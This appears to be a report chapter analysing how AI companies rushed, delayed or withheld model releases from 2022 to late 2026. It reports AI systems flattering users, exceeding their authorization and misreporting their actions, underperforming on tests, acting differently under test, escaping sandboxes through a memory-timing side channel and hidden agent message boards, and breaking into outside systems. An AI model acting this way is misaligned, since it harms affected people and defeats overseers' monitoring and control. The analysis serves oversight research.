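Microsoft could have known about the chatbot's problems before the wider launch. In November 2022 a user in India complained on one of its support forums that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. Sydney was the Bing chatbot's internal name. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 he had heard that the Deployment Safety Board learned of the Indian test from reports of the chatbot's strange behaviour, and then did nothing to stop that launch. If that is right, the unapproved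 test gave the board the kind of evidence a safety committee needs, and the board didn't use it.

Microsoft executives defended public testing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, as saying that month, "You have to get it out and test it with people." He had a point, because millions of users will try things that a small team never thinks of. Public testing works when the first failures are small and visible, as Bing's were, but it would be a terrible way to find out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

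OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case, because the company published a long account of its own mistake. On 25 April it finished rolling out a version of the model that was far too eager to please ChatGPT's users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

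The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding good answers, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had already received five major updates before this one. OpenAI followed its normal procedure. The automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. But Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some of the expert testers who talk to each new version before launch said this one felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression, and it relied on the good results and released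 the update.

OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The user trial couldn't have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model, and a flattering model does well on that measure. Like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had good grounds for concern but couldn't quantify it. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when it can't measure them well. That eases the burden of proof on testers, but someone still has to decide how much concern is enough to block a launch.

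xAI had more specific warnings about Grok's image tools. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that a new video feature produced topless clips of the singer Taylor Swift, although the reporter hadn't asked for nudity. Consumer groups then asked American regulators to investigate. In late December xAI nevertheless gave users of X an easy way to edit other people's photographs with Grok, and many used it to undress women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

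Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made, and that anyone who used Grok to create illegal material would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such material. X first restricted the feature to paying customers and, in mid-January 2026, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The company could evidently have added that block before the launch. Outsiders don't know what tests xAI ran on the feature, so they can't easily tell whether staff missed the danger or managers accepted it.

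### Safety reports published late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet, but didn't publish a model card with it. In 2023 the company had promised the White House a report on the safety tests for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, and it made similar promises in Seoul in 2024. A spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published it on 16 April. Google explained the delay by saying it had labelled the release "experimental", but anyone with a free account could use the model within days of the launch.

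OpenAI also released products before publishing their system cards. It took 23 days to publish the one for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and nearly three months for GPT-4o. Nolan and Kahn add that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4, an open-weight model, short and lacking in detail.

xAI took six weeks. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after Grok's posts about Hitler, and published a model card on 20 August. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic called the release irresponsible and reckless. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

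A late report is the mildest of these failures, since the tests may have been thorough and on time. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, told Nolan and Kahn that companies which can't keep even their basic promises about transparency are "clearly releasing models too quickly". That goes a little too far, as a company may just have too few people writing reports. But until the report appears, outsiders can't tell how well the company tested the model, and by the time they can object, millions of people may be using it.

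Companies sometimes decide that a model doesn't need a safety report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI responded to security researchers' concerns by pointing to its policy, which covers new models with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that its existing safeguards don't address. The decision was defensible, because o3, which came out two days later, was more capable at most difficult tasks. The same exception could be dangerous if a company underestimates a model, since it may not discover the mistake without running the full tests.

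### What commercial pressure does to a release gate

With GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI seems to have set the launch date first and given testers whatever time was left. This is probably the most common way for a safety check to fail under commercial pressure. A company can shorten a test with almost no consequences for itself and still truthfully say it did the test, whereas cancelling it would alarm staff and break a written rule. Reviews that were skipped outright mostly came to light because an insider spoke out or someone testified years later.

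No public evidence shows that a company in any of these cases measured a catastrophic ability above its own limit and then released the model without protections. GPT-4o's testers expected it to pass. A defender of the companies can therefore argue that executives cut corners on safety checks when they had good reason to think the danger was low, and that they were right.

A test matters most when everyone's expectation is wrong, which weakens that defence. Suppose one model in 50 has a dangerous ability that nobody expects. With the detection rates from the earlier example, a company that tests each model for six months would release an average of 0.05 dangerous models per 50, and a company that tests for a week would release 0.89, about 18 times as many. Yet at least 49 of the 50 models would be harmless at either company, so executives at the second company would see nearly every launch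 go well and could easily conclude that a week is enough.

The companies corrected several of these mistakes within days because users noticed them and posted about them online. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update after three days, and Microsoft limited Bing's conversations after ten. Someone using a model to design a weapon would have every reason to hide it, so these quick corrections give little reassurance that companies would catch catastrophic misuse as quickly.

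These cases, like the accidents in other industries, can't show how often checks fail. OpenAI's prominence among them also doesn't show that it is the most careless company, because former employees of xAI or Chinese developers may have had fewer chances to testify.

Nobody has traced a catastrophe, by California's definition or the companies' own, to any release in the table below. Some of the releases did cause harm, especially Grok, through the images it generated. Most of the early models were probably too weak to help cause a catastrophe, whether or not anyone had tested them.

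| Model or feature | Date | Check | What happened to the check | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Informing the board | Directors learned of the launch from Twitter, according to Toner | None linked to the board's ignorance |
| GPT-4 in Bing, India | Late 2022 | Deployment Safety Board approval | Microsoft went ahead without it | A user complained of misbehaviour |
| Bing chatbot | February 2023 | Response to early warnings | Microsoft launched despite complaints from the Indian test | Insults and threats to users |
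| Unnamed OpenAI model | By November 2023 | Internal safety board review | Altman wrongly said lawyers had waived it, according to Murati | None known |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risk; system card | OpenAI ran the tests in one week and published the card nearly three months late | A lawsuit blames the model for a death, which OpenAI disputes |
| Deep Research | February 2025 | System card | OpenAI published it 23 days late | None known |
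| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Model card | Google published it about three weeks late | None known |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | System card | OpenAI decided that none was needed | None known |
| o3 | April 2025 | Safety tests | Some testers had less than a week | None known |
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Expert testers' opinions | OpenAI launched although some testers found it "slightly off" | Flattery that could reinforce anger and impulsive behaviour |
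| Grok's instructions | May 2025 | Review of changes | Someone got around it, according to xAI | Unprompted claims about "white genocide" |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Model card | xAI published it six weeks late | None linked to the delay |
| Grok image editing | December 2025 | Response to early warnings | xAI launched without blocking sexualised edits of real people | An estimated three million sexualised images, some of children |

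## AI models delayed, restricted or withheld for safety

AI companies have also held models back, far more often in 2026 than in earlier years. A hold is a company's decision to delay, restrict or cancel a release or a training run for a stated safety reason. Companies usually announce holds, while rushed launches mostly become public through leaks, so the public record of holds is probably more complete.

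### Early holds, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several convincing paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers at Brown University had published their own replica. The nine-month delay let OpenAI watch how people used the smaller versions, but GPT-2 was far too weak to cause a catastrophe, and sceptics still cite the episode as a false alarm.

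Anthropic first withheld a model in the summer of 2022, when it finished training the first Claude. The model was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and he kept it for internal testing, partly because he didn't want to start a race. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, the race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told the magazine, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. The case supports Joe Benton's description of a trap in which one company's caution achieves little because a rival goes ahead.

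In July 2025 Altman indefinitely postponed the imminent release of OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. He said it needed more safety tests and that weights can't be taken back once released, according to Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν*, a Greek version of a TechCrunch report. He had already delayed the model in June, citing an unexpected research result. OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for the July delay. That day, the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, and the head of OpenAI's project said he wanted a model to be proud of in every respect.

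OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. It also published a study of the model's risks, so outsiders could at least examine the tests. OpenAI's staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, and found that it still fell short of the High threshold.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without delay, but with stronger safeguards than any earlier model. Its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Because Anthropic couldn't rule this out, it applied a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for the first time. These included tighter security around the model's weights and filters that block dangerous answers about such weapons. This is one of the clearest examples of a safety framework working as intended, because a worrying test result, rather than an accident, led the company to apply protections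 it had described in advance.

The same release exposed a weakness in Anthropic's safety policy, which the company had written itself and could change. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before it reached ASL-3. By May 2025 it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had also promised, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It had therefore followed the rules in force at the time.

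### Limited releases of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, saying the model was too dangerous for the public. The main worry was its skill at attacking computer systems. The Hugging Face breach came three months later, so Anthropic was acting on what it had learned about the model rather than responding to a public disaster.

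According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, and a company short of computing power may have other reasons to serve only a few customers. But four months is a long time in this industry, and would be a lot to give up for publicity. The delay also fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a company well ahead of its rivals has room to be careful.

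The safety of a limited release depends on how well the company controls who can log in. The restriction on Mythos didn't fully work, because an unauthorised group got access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

OpenAI gave up much less when it restricted GPT-6 Astra, its first model with a Critical cyber rating. It launched the model on 3 September after a short delay to strengthen security. Organisations in Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity users, got access first, and most paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI blocked advanced cyber tasks, such as writing working exploits for software flaws, for ordinary customers. Vetted specialists would gradually get fewer restrictions so they could confirm flaws and analyse malicious software, according to Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian report on the launch.

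OpenAI said these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. The model still has the dangerous ability, so safety depends on whether its refusals and the company's monitoring can withstand a determined attacker. But OpenAI could still sell nearly everything else Astra does, and it is easier for a company to keep blocking one kind of task than to go months without sales.

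By November, a Critical rating no longer kept a new model from ordinary subscribers for even a few days. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to several groups of paying customers. Both are rated Critical for cyber ability and High for biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for speeding up AI research, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). To compensate, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. The framework is working as intended if those measures work, but if they fail, a very large number of people can now use the ability that worried OpenAI in August.

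### OpenAI's training pauses and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped some model development for two weeks, Gulf News reported in *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

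OpenAI paused model training for 11 days in September after a model in training reached the internet, losing about 3% of a year's training time. The company used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its research systems, and the agents found several. They escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reported that in one experiment the agents passed information between isolated environments by measuring small differences in the speed of a processor's memory.

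OpenAI had kept a few connections open for services such as logging and authentication. Almost all of these services had a flaw that gave the agents some internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted training on 1 October. It now trains its frontier models without internet access, using stored copies of web pages instead. The company said it had found no escape route that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

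Outsiders could check more of this hold than of most others. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. But OpenAI did not describe the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened, so the public could not object beforehand.

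The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably OpenAI's best evidence that its internal process can stop a launch. On 28 September Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it told users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between respecting limits and giving up too easily on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models but didn't stay within its limits reliably enough.

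After a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Commercial considerations made it easier to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, however. A model that takes actions its user never authorised and then describes them badly is a poor product for business customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to cancel it. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier and could keep selling it. The company also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model in the cancelled model's generation, as the price comparison in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows. The replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra came out 50 days after the cancellation, and just before Anthropic's stock market debut, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted.

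Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in mid-September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, and he suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. About six weeks earlier, Meta had disclosed that Muse had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. KTVU reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let the model reach the internet. The delay is weak evidence for Zuckerberg's implied argument that AI companies can manage safety themselves, because it is a single case and came soon after the hack.

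### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026

Anthropic announced several measures at once, which some headlines conflated. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks for a future model. It moved the start from November to January to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models it has already built until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. It also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

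The fourth measure is the 14-day wait before a new model can help build more capable ones, with an exemption for safety work. Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that train and run its models to indefinite work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This may be a more meaningful commitment than the six weeks, because those employees would otherwise have been improving the next model.

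The company has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that other companies using AI to search for flaws are finding them on a similar scale. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before the company adopts important new training methods, it will also check whether they make a model harder to monitor.

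Amodei says no security incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the training delay. But Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that four of its models had escaped their test environments and entered real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system and read an individual's personal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments. Amodei may be right that none of this led directly to the later delay, but the company made that decision in a year when such break-ins were widely reported.

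The blog Tech Trenches criticises the lack of proof, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The blog concedes, however, that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something.

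If training begins in January, most of the delay was still to come when Amodei announced it on 30 November. A delay of exactly six weeks would put the original start no earlier than 20 November, so at most ten days of it had passed. If Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, the delay would be nearly nine weeks, and most of it would still have remained. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale research will continue during the delay, and that Amodei expects this to win back some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

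Tech Trenches also doubts the 14-day wait, because Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and nobody has promised to log which research jobs use a new model or to publish the log. The objection is fair, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as alignment research and also make the model more useful for building its successor.

Other critics think the whole approach is too weak. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the debut. Mowshowitz, who is less critical, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite real short-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances occasionally dictate its choices in ways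 outsiders can't easily see.

### How the stock market reacted

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on 30 November, according to WPXI. The share price doesn't really support the conclusion that investors reward caution, which a supporter of self-management might draw. Nor does it really support Tech Trenches' conclusion, based on the 7% rise that morning, that investors didn't see six weeks as a cost.

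For one thing, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The shares were up about 7% when the market opened, so more than half of the day's rise came later. But Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* shows that MSCI had announced the change about ten days earlier, and some traders had probably bought in advance. Index purchases don't guarantee a rise either. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* reports that SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July.

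Nolan reports a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. The company hasn't confirmed them and some experts doubt them, but they could easily have raised the share price too. The shares were already very volatile. They had fallen to $73.85 on 25 November and recovered by about 24% before Amodei published anything. They then reached $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

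The delay's effect would be hard to see in these movements. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $5 billion every six weeks. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, which puts its value at about $1.7 trillion at the share price just before the announcement. Losing six weeks of revenue would cost Anthropic about 0.3% of that, and it will lose much less because its existing models are still on sale. Nobody can pick out an effect of 0.3% in a share price that moved by 8% or more on several days in its first two weeks. The delay would matter more to investors if it let a rival take customers permanently, but that would take months to show.

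### What competitors did in the meantime

Freedom Bunker reports that Google completed a series of four Gemini 4 launches on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google had disclosed that Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May. Similar incidents led OpenAI to pause training but didn't stop Google from launching models in quick succession. Google may have improved its safeguards without a pause.

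OpenAI used its November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to compete directly with Anthropic. It priced the model 20% below GPT-6 Astra and claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the pause. While these models are new, a pause in general releases puts Anthropic at little disadvantage. The disadvantage will grow each month as competitors catch up, so early December is too soon to judge whether the pause can survive competition.

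Earlier delays are mixed evidence on whether a company will hold back a model when rivals are close. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for four months, but it believed it had a lead of several months. When OpenAI was closer to its rivals, it paused for 11 days or two weeks, or replaced the cancelled model within two months. A company may well be able to delay a release long enough to fix a known fault. It is much less clear that it would wait a year over a problem nobody knew how to solve while a competitor was already selling a similar model.

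### Telling a safety hold from a commercial one

The companies made all the decisions in the table below themselves, though some acted under heavy public pressure.

| Hold | Stated reason | Length | What customers could still use | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Mass-produced fake text | Nine months | Smaller versions | How people used the smaller versions |
| First Claude, 2022 | Starting a race | Until March 2023 | Nothing | Nothing at the time |
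| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | More safety tests | About three weeks | OpenAI's other models | A study published at release |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | No delay | The model, with filters | Published test results |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Cyber ability | About four months | Access for selected organisations | Those organisations could try it |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Critical cyber ability | Continuing | Everything except advanced cyber tasks | Anyone with access can test the refusals |
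| OpenAI's summer pause, 2026 | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks | Existing models | The breach itself |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Internet access during training | 11 days | Existing models | Findings by METR and Redwood Research |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Exceeding its authority | Cancelled, replaced after 50 days | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Little beyond OpenAI's statement |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Weight security and alignment | At least six weeks | Existing models | A disclosure in the prospectus, but no dates |
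| Anthropic's general releases, 2026 | Weak misuse detection | Until Anthropic is satisfied | Existing models | Whether new models appear |

Companies have sometimes acted on what they found out about their own models, as with Opus 4, Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, rather than only after a public embarrassment. The two training pauses followed containment failures, although OpenAI discovered the September failure itself. The tests seem to have worked better for detecting abilities and behaviour the companies were already looking for than for detecting whether a model could get out of the test.

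Motives are harder to establish, because one decision can serve both safety and profit. Anthropic's training delay is an example. Theft of its model weights could give criminals a dangerous model, but the weights are also the company's most valuable property, and in the prospectus Anthropic gave protecting its intellectual property as a reason for the delay. The company would have had some reason to improve its security even if its models were harmless. Moving 100 people from building models to work on alignment and safeguards is harder to explain by self-interest.

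While it lasts, a hold made for selfish reasons protects the public as well as one made for safety. The motive matters for predicting what the company will do when safety and profit conflict, and the best evidence of motive is a hold that a less careful company wouldn't have made. In an example with invented figures, 80% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones would announce a six-week delay that costs them little. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that a company was careful should raise that to 57% after such a delay. If 40% of careful companies but only 5% of careless ones would give up four months of sales, a hold of that length should raise the chance from 50% to 89%. On this reasoning, the Mythos hold is stronger evidence about Anthropic than the delay it announced in November, although Tech Trenches notes that the longer hold got much less attention.

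Outsiders can also check whether the company said beforehand what would trigger the hold and what would end it. Anthropic had published the rule that led to the safeguards on Opus 4. But it has given no measurable standard for ending its current pause on general releases, so if it resumes, outsiders would not be able to tell whether it did so because its safeguards were ready or because a competitor had started to win its customers.

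Even when a company sincerely withholds a model at its own expense, that reveals little about how many dangerous models it misses. If its process caught only half of dangerous models, it would still have a 94% chance of catching at least one of the first four, and it could truthfully cite that one as proof that it stops launches when necessary.

Anthropic has promised to extend the training delay in January if it isn't satisfied with its progress. That will be the harder test for the company, whose newest public models may be two months old by then.

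## Whether a company can recognise a dangerous model in time

A company can hold back a dangerous model only if it discovers the danger first. OpenAI had mixed success at this in the summer of 2026. Four weeks before it launched GPT-6 Astra, its testers suspected that the model had a dangerous cyber ability. But in July, other OpenAI models escaped their test systems and broke into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI worked out what had happened only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

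### From a test score to a verdict

Testers can't ask a model to shut down a real power grid, so they measure something safer that needs similar skills. In a cyber test, for example, they might give the model a program with a known flaw and count how often it exploits it. Someone then has to decide what the score implies about a real attack.

A low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Drawing out a model's full ability, which researchers call "elicitation", includes giving the model many attempts. A model that succeeds at a difficult task 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but a 98% chance in 200. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked needs only one success, so a model with an average score of 2% could still be seriously dangerous.

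Companies can allow for this by acting before a model's score reaches the dangerous level. If $T$ is the score at which a model becomes dangerous, $e$ is the most by which the tests are likely to underestimate it, and $g$ is the most it could improve before the next test, the company should act at a score of

$$S = T - e - g$$

For example, if $T$ is 80, $e$ is 10 and $g$ is 15, the company should act at 55. All three inputs are guesses, and $e$ is the hardest to estimate because it depends on abilities the testers failed to find. A cautious company would choose a wide margin and accept that it will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

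If the results are still unclear, the company has to compare the consequences of each possible mistake. Suppose that wrongly restricting a safe model costs $1 billion, and wrongly releasing a dangerous one does $200 billion of harm. The company should then treat the model as dangerous if it thinks the chance of that is above about 0.5%. Assuming danger puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the model, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to wait. This approach still depends on someone suspecting the danger, and experts can interpret the same evidence differently, as METR and Anthropic did over one of Anthropic's thresholds.

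### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its first judgement, that it couldn't rule out this level of ability in Astra, on a few days of early test scores and the opinions of experts. When it announced this judgement on 7 August, OpenAI said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also set up automated monitors to read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions. The company took these steps before it was sure Astra had this ability, as it must if its rule is to assume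 danger it can't rule out.

OpenAI then looked for firmer evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws that are already public, but information about those flaws might have been in its training data, so some of its answers could have come from there. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, while producing far less text. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is closer to what the Critical threshold describes.

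Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

Someone who wanted a lower rating could have objected that the threshold refers to "many" systems without giving a number, and that the published examples cover only a few. To its credit, OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. But the Critical rating didn't prevent the launch, which went ahead two days later. Giving the same rating would be a harder test of the company's judgement if it meant cancelling a model.

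### What the tests can miss

Once a model gets every question on a test right, testers can't tell how far its ability exceeds the hardest one or whether its successor is any better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions two older tests that the company dropped for this reason, both of which measured whether a model resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Replacing an exhausted test can be slow, since a cybersecurity test needs software flaws recent enough to be absent from the training data. The new V8 test has only 20 such flaws. If a model exploited ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar flaws would run from about 27% to 73%.

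A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built tests in which a model faced very hard or impossible tasks and could try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could produce the same result. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

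OpenAI also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work, in which its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but a much smaller one than the fall from 56% to zero. The two exercises measured different things, so the contrast doesn't prove that Astra recognised the artificial tests. Still, results from ordinary work are probably a better guide to how the model will behave in use.

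Testers have to worry about deliberately low scores too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without getting caught when staff pushed it to. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra ever did this unprompted. This ability doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating, because a model can't get a perfect score by underperforming. It matters more for a future model whose low scores suggest that it is safe.

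Even a genuine test score can be a poor guide to what people will do with a model. Models do well on written questions about biology, which has led companies to worry that they could help novices make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory, using a randomised trial of 153 people run between June and August 2025. One group could use AI models and the other relied on the internet. Participants attempted tasks that together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic material.

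Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success.

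The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time.

The trial also ended about 15 months before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company rates High for biology and chemistry, so the trial's results may not apply to today's models. A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, and companies release new models every few months, so by the time a company had the best evidence about one model, its customers would probably be using another. Anthropic had to decide on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before this trial began. The results suggest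 that models of that generation may have been less dangerous than written tests implied, but Anthropic was still right to act on the evidence it had.

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

Safety tests can cause harm. To measure a model's full ability, testers switch off the safeguards that normally stop it from attacking anything, and they rely on a sealed computer system to contain it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing this way broke into Hugging Face. The main model involved was an experimental one that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release.

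OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behaviour back to May. Agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving each other notes in a shared software service, which became an improvised message board. OpenAI's staff had several chances to recognise what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Engineers didn't understand the wider significance until July |
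| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
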